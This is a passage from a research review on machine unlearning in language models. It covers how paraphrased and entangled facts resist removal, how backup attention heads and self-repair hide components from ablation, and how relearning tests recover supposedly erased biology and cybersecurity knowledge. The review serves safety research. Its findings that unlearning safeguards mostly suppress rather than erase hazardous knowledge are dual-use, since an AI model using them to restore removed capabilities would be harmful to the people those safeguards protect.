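| Llama2-7B, Eval-DU+ | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemma2-2B, Eval-DU+ | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, Eval-DU+ | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
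| Llama2-7B, TOFU+ | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, TOFU+ | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The differences are small but consistent. Compared with using one wording for everything, paraphrasing only the forget set gave a worse trade-off in 19 of 20 comparisons. Paraphrasing only the retain set gave a better trade-off in 19 and tied in one. Paraphrasing both gave a better trade-off in 18 and tied in two.

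### Why copies alone don't explain the results

Paraphrasing the forget set lowered the area by an average of 0.03 when the retain set had one wording, but by less than 0.01 when it had three. This doesn't fit the idea that each wording leaves a separate copy of a fact, as Liu and colleagues suggested dropout does. If each wording did leave a copy, three wordings should make the fact harder to remove however the model had learned everything else.

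Ease of removal seems to depend on how firmly the model holds the forget set relative to the retain set. This matches the curvature calculation for flat minima, in which protecting everything equally left the damage unchanged. Redundancy could still be involved if it also protects the knowledge the developer wants to keep. However, if it protected both sets equally, the area should not change when both have three wordings, and it rose by about 0.03. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to tidier storage, though they did not look inside the models to check.

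Part of the gain comes from dividing by the starting scores. Before unlearning, Llama2-7B gave the correct Eval-DU+ answers an average probability of 0.47 if it had learned one wording and 0.68 if it had learned three. A developer removing a dangerous capability needs the model to end up with little knowledge of it, however much it started with. When unlearning had reduced the forget score to 0.1, the retain score was between 0.14 and 0.22 for the model with one wording and between 0.15 and 0.25 for the model with three. The two models would end up similar, but the one with three wordings would have lost more knowledge. So paraphrasing everything did not make removal harder, but the evidence that it made removal easier is weaker.

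The experiment also can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. All the models in each comparison trained for the same number of passes through the data, so a model given three wordings of a fact saw that fact three times as often as a model given one. A fairer test would show one model a fact 15 times in the same wording and another the same fact five times in each of three wordings.

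Varied training data creates a separate problem if the forget set covers only some of the wordings. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, fine-tuned small language models on harmful questions and answers, such as how to sabotage a car's brakes, along with 50 paraphrases of each target. When they unlearned only the original wording from a one-billion-parameter model, seven of eight methods left it better at answering the paraphrases than it had been before fine-tuning. Training on the paraphrases also made the original wording harder to forget. Some of the methods kept training on the rest of the data, which included the paraphrases, so they may have reinforced the knowledge they were meant to remove.

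Adding paraphrases to the forget set is an easy remedy that sometimes helps. Wu and colleagues tested it on the Llama2-7B model that had learned all of Eval-DU+ in three wordings. Unlearning with three wordings instead of one raised the area from 0.62 to 0.72 for task vectors, but by only 0.01 for gradient ascent.

### Facts mixed within a passage

Real documents rarely state one fact at a time. In a second study, Wu and colleagues taught models the same facts using passages that each covered everything about one person, again in three versions. They then tried to remove either single facts or everything about a few people. In another version of Eval-DU+, each fact in a passage had its own sentence. The table compares the average areas with those for models that learned each fact separately.

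| Model and dataset | Separate facts | Mixed passages, removing single facts | Mixed passages, removing whole people | One fact per sentence, removing single facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Eval-DU+ | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Gemma2-2B, Eval-DU+ | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, Eval-DU+ | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Llama2-7B, TOFU+ | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.60 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, TOFU+ | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |

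Mixing the facts lowered the area by about 0.13 on average, roughly four times the effect of paraphrasing only the forget set. The areas are close to 0.5, so unlearning removed the facts the researchers wanted to keep almost as fast as those they wanted to remove. Giving each fact its own sentence undid nearly all the harm for Llama2-7B but much less of it for Qwen3-4B.

Training on the retain set during unlearning didn't solve the problem. For Llama2-7B on TOFU+, the area reached 0.73 when this method removed everything about an author, but stayed below 0.48 when it removed single facts from mixed passages.

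Wu and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts with shared wording together, so it also loses them together. This fits the finding that training on varied biographies tied all of a person's facts to their name. Training that makes a fact easy to find may also link it to other facts about the same subject.

Bundled facts can be easier to remove if the developer wants to remove all of them. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) studied how strongly facts about Harry Potter connect to one another in a model. The model recalled well-connected facts more easily before unlearning, but those facts were the least likely to survive gradient ascent with a penalty to limit other changes. According to the paper, this is because unlearning each fact also damages the weights it shares with its neighbours in the forget set. Connections to facts in the retain set would spread the damage to knowledge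 the developer wants to keep.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) provides more direct evidence that entanglement causes this damage. The researchers trained six small language models on Wikipedia. The models differed in how separately they stored biology from other subjects. At the same level of forgetting, unlearning biology did about a quarter as much damage in the most separated models under two of the three unlearning methods, and about three quarters as much under the third. Text about dangerous pathogens usually contains plenty of ordinary biology, so it probably resembles the mixed passages more than the separate facts.

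### Common facts and memorized images

Repetition during pretraining seems to make facts harder to remove. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies, showing one group of people ten times as often as the rest. They then made the models unlearn questions and answers about one kind of fact, such as each person's employer. In the smallest model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the researchers gave the model the start of a biography, it completed the employer's name about 20 percentage points more accurately for the frequently shown people. Larger models also failed the questions but kept even more of this knowledge. Training a model to reply "I don't know" left its completions at least 98% accurate, so it had suppressed the knowledge without losing it.

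The researchers found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B, a language model with public pretraining data. They compared frequent and rare facts, such as national capitals and who wrote particular books. The frequent facts appeared at least 100 times as often in the data as the rare ones. For the same damage to other abilities, unlearning removed less of the frequent knowledge than of the rare knowledge. Even when the model stopped giving a frequent answer, its performance on a true-or-false test of that answer stayed at 99% or higher.

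Neither experiment isolates the effect of repetition. The extra biographies of the frequent group used newly chosen wordings, so variety increased too. Frequent facts about the real world also tend to connect to more of a model's other knowledge. For example, the capital of France appears in texts about art, war and food. These connections may explain part of the difficulty of unlearning frequent facts. The result is mildly encouraging for hazardous knowledge, because specialized details are probably rare in pretraining data, and filtering out even some of the documents that contain them could make later unlearning easier. But the general laboratory methods that a weapons project would also need are much more common.

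Earlier work on image classifiers seems to point the other way. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, found that most methods struggled more with images that a classifier had memorized, which tend to be unusual ones. Like Tang and Khanna, they scored each unlearned classifier against a retrained one:

score = (1 − *d*_forget) × (1 − *d*_retain) × (1 − *d*_test),

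where each *d* is the difference between the two classifiers' accuracies on that set of images. Suppose both classifiers label 95% of the forgotten images correctly and also agree in accuracy on the other two sets. The score is then a perfect 1, although the ability is intact. Common images therefore count as easy to unlearn, whereas Krishnan and colleagues wanted the model to stop knowing the fact. Methods that teach wrong labels reversed the trend and did better on memorized images, because they push accuracy down even where a retrained classifier would be right.

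The same study's finding on entanglement agrees better with the language model results. Zhao and colleagues scored entanglement by dividing how much the classifier's representations varied within the forget and retain sets by the distance between the two sets. They chose forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high scores (about 310, 1,077 and 1,612 on CIFAR-10). Every method did worse with high entanglement than with low. Methods that teach wrong labels declined most, probably because a wrong label for a forgotten image also spreads to similar images in the retain set.

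### From invented facts to hazardous capabilities

The paraphrasing results concern knowledge that models acquired in fine-tuning, but hazardous knowledge usually comes from pretraining. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared how the two kinds of knowledge respond to unlearning in models that process both images and text. They fine-tuned the models on invented people and landmarks, then applied the same unlearning settings to these and to real people and landmarks that the models already knew. Knowledge of the invented ones collapsed within the first pass through the unlearning data, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly.

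One reason may be that unlearning can reverse the fine-tuning, since the earlier weights lack the new facts but keep everything else. Wu and colleagues partly avoided this shortcut because their retain set also came from fine-tuning, so returning to the earlier weights would have erased that set too. For Eval-DU+, they also used the same next-word objective as pretraining. But they did not pretrain any models, citing the cost, and paraphrasing could matter more or less for knowledge that a model has learned from trillions of words.

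A hazardous capability is also broader than a list of facts. Each fact in these datasets has one correct answer, and the developer knows which answers to remove. Someone planning a biological attack would also need a model to choose between methods, diagnose failed experiments and adapt published protocols.

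## Backup components and the limits of ablation

To remove a capability from a model, a developer first has to find the parts responsible for it, usually by ablating (switching off) one part at a time and measuring how much worse the model performs. This can be badly misleading in language models, because later parts often compensate for the missing one. They do so even in a model trained without dropout, which researchers first suspected was the cause. This compensation is an obstacle for a developer who ablates parts one by one, but probably a smaller one for a developer who fine-tunes.

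### How a backup hides from ablation

Locating a behaviour by ablation usually works as follows:

1. Choose prompts that call for the behaviour, and a number that measures it. This is often a logit, the score that a model gives a possible next word before it converts its scores into probabilities.
2. Run the model normally and record the number.
3. Replace the output of one component with zeros, with its average output or with its output on an unrelated prompt, and run the model again.
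4. Score the component by how far the number fell.
5. Repeat for every component, and treat those with the highest scores as the location of the behaviour.

Ablation assumes that the rest of the model behaves as before. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. A backup head adds nothing while the main head is working but adds 2 when it is missing, so ablating the main head lowers the logit by only 1.

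| Heads removed | Main head adds | Backup adds | Total | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | – |
| Main head | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Backup | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The main head scores only 1, although it supplies all 3, and the backup scores 0. If a developer removed the main head, two thirds of the behaviour would remain, and the scores would not show which component was producing it.

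Researchers can measure self-repair because a language model adds up its components' outputs before turning the sum into logits. This lets them calculate how much each component by itself adds to the right answer's logit, which they call its direct effect. Here the main head has a direct effect of 3, but removing it lowers that logit by only 1, so self-repair is 2.

### Testing the dropout explanation

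In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found backup attention heads while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one name. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands over a drink, and the model has to name the recipient. The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output.

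The researchers removed all three name movers at once to check for heads they had missed. The gap between the logits of the right and wrong names, which measures how strongly the model favors the right one, fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had taken over much of the name movers' role. Four of these closely resembled the name movers, but the others normally behaved differently, and one of those mostly copied the wrong name. A search for heads that resembled the name movers would therefore have missed some of the backups.

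Wang and colleagues hypothesized that dropout caused this by training the model to cope with parts that fail. This is plausible, since GPT-2 used 10% dropout, but they did not test it.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a seven-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained without any form of dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that required a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They then ablated one layer at a time, replacing the output of either all its attention heads or its feed-forward part with the same component's output on other prompts.

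"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" found that ablating an attention layer sometimes made a later attention layer contribute more to the right answer. The paper calls this the Hydra effect. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, this and other changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the right answer's logit.

The result from McGrath and colleagues shows that self-repair can develop without dropout. They say this disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout may still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and one removed a few heads while the other removed whole layers.

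In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text, in seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes removing a head made the model predict the right word more strongly.

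Their models include GPT-2, which used dropout, and Llama-7B, whose developers report none. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair. These studies do not show whether dropout increases it, because the main analysis does not compare models by dropout and these two also differ in size and training data. Measuring self-repair in pairs of models that differ only in dropout, such as those Liu and colleagues pretrained, would help answer that.

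Backups may have other causes. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may sometimes break a component, a kind of "natural dropout" that favors models with backups. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that each layer refines an estimate produced by the layers before it. If several heads can do the same job, the earliest one does it and the rest have nothing left to do. If that head is removed, a later one does the job instead. Rushing and Nanda offer some supporting evidence, such as similar heads in different layers, but they call the idea speculative. If either explanation is right, a developer can't avoid backups just by leaving out dropout.

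### Compensation without a copy

Some self-repair happens without a backup component. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers often reduce the logit of the most likely answer. When an ablated attention layer no longer promotes that answer, these layers reduce its logit by less.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the right answer, a later layer responds by subtracting 2, and everything else adds 5, for a total of 6. Without the head, the later layer subtracts nothing, so the total is 5. The drop is 1, as in the backup example, but no other component has taken over the head's function. The remaining 5 comes from components that were already supplying it, and a developer could look for those by ordinary ablation.

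In McGrath and colleagues' model, later attention layers accounted for more of the compensation when an early layer was ablated. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, nearly all the compensation came from feed-forward layers suppressing the model's answer less. Rushing and Nanda found that much of the compensation can come from a few neurons. Each feed-forward layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but in over 40% of the cases they examined for one head, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied with the prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens.

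Some compensation is simply arithmetic. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides its internal state by a measure of that state's size, a step called layer normalization. Removing a head often makes the state smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the state counts for more. If *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S*′ the divisor after it, Rushing and Nanda show that for a head with no later components to influence,

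change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor has offset more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this as a rough indication.

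Even in GPT-2, the eight backup heads account for only part of the backup behavior. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much different heads added to the gap between the two names before and after removing the name movers.

| Source | Normal model | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
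| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Total gap, including other components | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The known backups gained 1.11, but the other heads gained slightly more, 1.17. One of the heads whose contribution rose most normally pushes against the right name, so some of the gain probably came from reduced opposition. Normalization doesn't fully explain the backups, since their importance still grew about 80% as much when Gong and colleagues kept the normalization divisor fixed.

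The amount of self-repair therefore does not measure how many copies of a fact a model stores. Even a genuine backup head does not have to hold a second copy. In the GPT-2 task, the prompt contains the right name, so the backup heads duplicate the step of copying that name, not a stored fact. Two heads could also retrieve a fact from the same place in the weights, and erasing it there would stop both heads from retrieving it.

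### Looking for backups after removing the main part

Gong and colleagues use self-repair to find backups. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set of main parts that the researcher already knows. It ablates each remaining part twice, once in the normal model and once in a model without the main parts, and ranks the parts by how much their effect grows:

score of part *u* = size of *u*'s effect without the main parts − size of *u*'s effect with them.

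In the worked example, removing the backup reduces performance by 0 when the main head is present and by 2 when it is absent, so the score is 2. An irrelevant head scores 0, and so does a head that is equally important in both conditions. The actual method uses a squared measure of how much the model's predictions change across all possible next words, giving more weight to likely words, so it can be calculated without knowing the right answer.

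Gong and colleagues tested whether the method could find GPT-2's eight known backup heads among the 141 heads other than the name movers. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

| How the heads are ranked | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the normal model | 0.603 |
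| Best of the standard attribution scores for the normal model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head without the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The score depended on which heads the researchers removed. It fell to about 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. The backups were still somewhat detectable in the normal model, where ranking heads by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers scored 0.93.

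The top of the list can be unreliable even when the ROC-AUC is high. Only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups, and the top 20 contained six. Some of the others may be backups that nobody had identified, but a developer who removed just the top eight would leave half of the known ones in place.

The second measure, incompleteness, is how differently a proposed circuit and the whole model respond to losing the same components. The researchers remove the name movers from both and compare how much the gap between the names changes. If it falls by 0.3 in the whole model but by 0.8 in the circuit, incompleteness is 0.5, which suggests that the circuit lacks some of the parts that compensate for the loss. GPT-2's circuit without backups scored 0.47. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads reduced the score to 0.24, compared with 0.30 when adding the known backups and 0.50 when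 adding random heads.

This supports the method less strongly than the ROC-AUC does. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed gave a better result, 0.18, even though it was much worse at finding the known backups. Gong and colleagues argue that this simpler ranking picks heads with large effects of any kind. As evidence, they show that the effect of removing its top eight heads less closely resembles the effect of removing the known backups.

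The study also tested the method on eight other models from six families, using a different behaviour, in which the model continues a random sequence of tokens it has already seen once. In all eight, adding the heads that the method chose completed the circuit better than adding the same number of random heads. In five of the eight, the chosen heads also did better than the model's next most typical heads for this behaviour, which is a tougher comparison. None of the study's models has more than nine billion parameters, and copying a sequence is much simpler than planning an experiment.

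In a further test on GPT-2, Gong and colleagues compared the rankings with a direct measure of repair. They removed the main heads, then held each remaining head at its normal output so that it could not compensate, and recorded how much further performance fell. The two rankings agreed more than chance would predict in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Outside the well-studied example, the method gives a developer only weak evidence about which heads compensate.

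Finding some backups also doesn't guarantee that no others exist. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit already included the eight backups, and it looked complete when they removed heads at random or one type at a time. But when they searched for the combinations of heads whose removal made the circuit and the whole model differ most, the difference reached 87% of the original gap between the names.

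### What backups mean for removal

Backups make a capability harder to remove by ablation, but the extra computation can be modest. Conditional co-ablation took six minutes on one graphics processor for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. A developer could remove the main parts, then repeatedly search for backups and remove them, though knowing when to stop is a harder problem than the computation.

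The extra damage may also be modest in this case. Removing GPT-2's name movers and their known backups changed its predictions on unrelated text less than removing the name movers and eight random heads did (0.09 compared with 0.24 on a standard measure of the difference between predictions). But the name movers support a narrow behaviour in a small model, and the parts that support a broad capability probably have more other functions.

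A developer may also be able to remove earlier parts of the model that both the main parts and their backups depend on. In GPT-2, the name movers and their backups both rely on earlier heads that signal which name to ignore. Gong and colleagues found that removing these earlier heads reduced the gap between the names by 1.31, while removing the three name movers reduced it by only 0.28. The heads that write an answer are therefore not always the best ones to remove, even if they have the largest direct effects. However, removing earlier parts carries its own risk, because more of the model's other abilities may depend on them.

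Fine-tuning changes the weights gradually, which may make backups easier to deal with. In the worked example, let *h* be the strength of the main head, from 1 (normal) to 0 (gone), and *b* the strength of the backup. The total is

3*h* + 2(1 − *h*)*b*.

The gradient for *b* is 2(1 − *h*), which is 0 while the main head works normally, so gradient ascent starts by weakening only the main head. The gradient for the backup rises to 1 when the main head is at half strength and to 2 when the main head is gone. If the developer keeps fine-tuning, the process therefore weakens the backup too, even if no one has located it.

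The backup still slows the process, because the gradient for the main head starts at 1 instead of 3. If the backup could restore all 3, both gradients would start at 0 and fine-tuning would initially stall. Self-repair is usually incomplete, however, so a complete stall should be rare.

GPT-2's backups respond gradually, as this argument requires. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter, the average effect of removing a backup rose steadily from 0.05 to 0.10. The effect was above zero even with the name movers at full strength, so fine-tuning would have something to act on from the start. Gong and colleagues did not change any weights, so their results don't show that fine-tuning would erase the backups rather than merely suppress the output.

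The most relevant evidence on unlearning is the study that linked hard examples to diffuse circuits, *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*. It predicts how hard an example will be to unlearn by comparing its circuit with two reference circuits. One comes from examples that were easy to unlearn in trial runs and the other from examples that resisted. If *s*_easy and *s*_hard are the similarities to these references, the predicted difficulty is

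(1 − *s*_easy) ÷ [(1 − *s*_easy) + (1 − *s*_hard)].

An example whose similarity is 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.4 to the hard one scores 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, so it should be fairly easy to unlearn.

The researchers used these scores to choose easy and hard forget sets from a collection of facts about invented authors. The table averages the results of four unlearning methods. A higher forgetting score means the model's answers match the correct ones less closely. Before unlearning, the forgetting score was 22.0.

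| Forget set | Forgetting | Performance on retained facts | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted easy | 61.1 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| Standard | 57.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| Predicted hard | 43.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 |

The hard facts were more difficult to remove, and removing them did slightly more damage. Some of this is unsurprising, because the reference examples were chosen by how well they resisted unlearning. But the pattern held for all four methods, including ones the researchers had not used to choose the references.

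The paper interprets the diffuse circuits of hard examples as a sign of redundant and entangled storage. However, it traces those circuits in the normal model, before any unlearning, when a dormant backup has little or no effect. The gradient-based tracing method it describes is also closely related to one that scored 0.58 in Gong and colleagues' search for GPT-2's backups, not much better than chance. The hard examples may therefore depend on many parts that are all active at once, whether or not those parts have backups. Tracing the circuits again after ablating their most important connections would show whether the hard examples also have more backups.

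## Unlearning in language models and recovery by relearning

Backup components may be less of an obstacle to fine-tuning than to ablation, but the standard ways of unlearning by fine-tuning leave most of the knowledge recoverable. A little more training restores it, including facts that aren't in the new training data. The evidence suggests that these methods mostly block knowledge without erasing it. Models trained without dropout also recover the knowledge quickly, so fast recovery doesn't require robustness training.

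### Three unlearning losses

Let π(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to a text *x*. Gradient ascent with a retain term minimizes

average of log π(*x*) over the forget set + λ · (ordinary loss on the retain set),

where λ sets how strongly training protects the retain set. Researchers often call this version gradient difference. Its first term has no lower limit. Halving a text's probability lowers the term by 0.69 whether the probability was one in ten or one in a billion. Training therefore keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing the text, and the damage can spread to other abilities.

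Negative preference optimization (NPO) eases off as it succeeds. Let *r* be the text's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. The loss, in the form given by Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, is

−(2/β) · average of log σ(−β log *r*),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant. Each text's gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β). If β is 1, this multiplier starts at 1. It falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as probable as it was, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. NPO therefore does less damage to other abilities, but stopping early could also leave the knowledge close to returning. Developers usually add a retain term here too.

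For RMU, which acts on activations, the developer picks a random direction *u* and keeps it fixed. If *h*(*t*) is the activation for token *t* at a chosen layer and *h*₀(*t*) is its value in the original model, the loss is

‖*h*(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖² on hazardous text + α · ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² on harmless text.

The constant *c* sets the size of the target, and α sets the weight of the retain term. Suppose two hazardous sentences originally produce activations of (3, 1) and (1, 4), and *c*·*u* is (10, 0). RMU trains the model to produce activations close to (10, 0) for both, so later layers can no longer distinguish the sentences. The weights in those layers may still contain all the information they did before.

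### How a relearning test works

A relearning test that fine-tunes the model on the whole forget set also teaches it the answers again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided the problem by testing only facts that the retraining never showed:

1. Choose facts that give no clue to one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out.
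2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on four fifths of them.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

If the model answers the questions in step 4 well, the retraining can't have taught it the answers, so they were still in the weights.

For hazardous knowledge, Deeb and Roger took the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity and removed any that overlapped, leaving 785. They retrained the models on 628 of these for up to six passes and tested them on the other 157. They also used MMLU questions and the dates of twentieth-century events. Unlearning used plain sentences stating the facts, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so the result didn't depend on a single format.

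The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original one on the held-out facts:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) ÷ (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

Suppose the original model scores 65% and the unlearned model scores 60%. The recovery rate is 60/65, or 92%. In practice, this rate never falls to zero, because random guessing still gets a quarter of the answers right, which here would give a rate of 25/65, or 38%. If we count only accuracy above this 25% baseline, the unlearned model has recovered 35 of 40 points, or 88%.

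Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They applied three unlearning methods, gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that reduced accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep by at most 5%. For knowledge from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. A model that originally scored 65% would therefore recover to at least 57%, or about four fifths of its original accuracy above guessing. They chose the best result from several retraining settings, which slightly biases the results towards recovery, but their margin of error was at most 5.5 percentage points.

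Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained knowledge to 25%, relearning still recovered the historical dates.

They also checked that the test detects hidden knowledge. They taught a model random birthdays while holding the second half of its layers fixed, until it answered 98% correctly. They then made the model unlearn some of the birthdays while holding the first half fixed, so what the first half had learned was still there. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 82%. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

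A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the rest. Deeb and Roger warn that their test would then miss knowledge that was still present.

### Results on newer models

Other researchers have repeated the test. Guo, Wen and colleagues, in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, used Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B with the reduced set of WMDP questions. Xiao and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B with smaller sets of 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions, and retrained for 100 passes. The table gives accuracy on the held-out questions for Guo and colleagues, but for Xiao and colleagues it gives the average probability that the model assigned to the right answer.

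| Model and questions | Original | NPO, after unlearning | NPO, after relearning | RMU, after unlearning | RMU, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, both subjects | 65.6 | 35.6 | 58.4 | 29.9 | 64.9 |
| Zephyr 7B, both subjects | 59.2 | 41.4 | 49.7 | 24.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 23.9 | 57.1 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 64.0 | 25.9 | 66.7 | 26.7 | 49.8 |

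Recovery was nearly complete in most rows. Gradient difference did not prevent it on Llama 3 8B either, where accuracy rose from 30.5% after unlearning to 62.4% after relearning. The main exception for RMU is biology on Llama-3.1-8B, but unlearning had also cut that model's MMLU score from 65.1 to 45.5, so some of the unrecovered accuracy probably reflects general damage. NPO looks more durable in the first two rows than in the last two. The 100 passes of retraining may explain the difference, since Deeb and Roger used at most six.

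A larger model recovered most of its lost accuracy without being fine-tuned on any hazardous questions. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which lowered its accuracy on cybersecurity from 58.3% to 47.9%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised it to 55.2%, recovering about 70% of the loss.

Some of the smaller reported recoveries could be due to guessing. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made three-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models unlearn facts about celebrities until they answered none of the test questions correctly. After retraining on a tenth of the forget set, the Llama model answered 68% of the other questions correctly if the unlearning had used gradient ascent, 53% after RMU and 18% after NPO. Each question had three options, so random answers would score about 33%. The gradient ascent and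 RMU results are well above that level, but the NPO result is below it. Llama models fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless instructions scored 13% to 33%, which is also no better than guessing, although Yang and colleagues count these scores as recovery too.

Studies disagree on whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered when it was first added by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught Llama 3 8B invented birthdays. After unlearning by gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to the level of guessing. Only RMU left the birthdays recoverable. Deeb and Roger conclude that tests on invented facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is. But Guo and colleagues found that after gradient ascent on the same model, relearning raised accuracy on the birthdays from 23.5% to 87.2%. With gradient difference on Zephyr 7B, accuracy rose only from 32.5% to 46.5%.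 The dataset may be one cause of the conflict, since Deeb and Roger report that the birthdays came back when they used an early version that contained some duplicate names.

### What unlearning changes inside a model

The outputs alone don't reveal whether unlearning damaged the stored facts or something else. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the damage by putting parts of the original model back. A feed-forward layer's output is a weighted sum of "value vectors":

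output = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*v*ₙ.

The vectors *v* are fixed weights, and earlier research suggests they store facts. The layer calculates the coefficients *m* for each prompt, and they determine how much each vector contributes.

Hong and colleagues made LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each. They then restored one type of component at a time, in five consecutive layers, and scored how much closer the outputs came to those of the original model, with 1 meaning complete recovery. Restoring the value vectors gave a score below 0.001. Restoring the outputs of attention heads in the deeper layers gave a score above 0.4, and restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers gave at least 0.8.

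The low score is more informative than the high ones. If unlearning had erased facts from the value vectors, restoring those vectors should have helped at least a little. It didn't, so unlearning had evidently left them almost unchanged. The restored coefficients behind the high scores came from running the original model, which knew the answers, so the coefficients themselves could have supplied the knowledge.

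Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual neurons. They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer as its activation multiplied by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. Neurons with positive values support the answer, and those with negative values oppose it. After most of the unlearning methods they tried, opposition had grown more than support had shrunk. Suppose support for an answer starts at 5 with no opposition. If unlearning reduces support to 4 and adds opposition of 4, the answer disappears with most of its support intact. Retraining then only has to weaken the new opposition.

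In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked how Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B changed internally during unlearning and relearning. For each layer, they compared the main direction of variation in the activations before and after, along with a broader measure of similarity. They sent the models up to 100 unlearning requests in a row. The table shows Yi-6B's accuracy on scientific abstracts and computer code after 100 rounds of gradient ascent without a retain term. Relearning used the forget set.

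| Stage | Forget set, gentle updates | Retain set, gentle updates | Forget set, updates ten times larger | Retain set, updates ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9 | 65.5 | 78.9 | 65.5 |
| After unlearning | 16.8 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After relearning | 80.8 | 65.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

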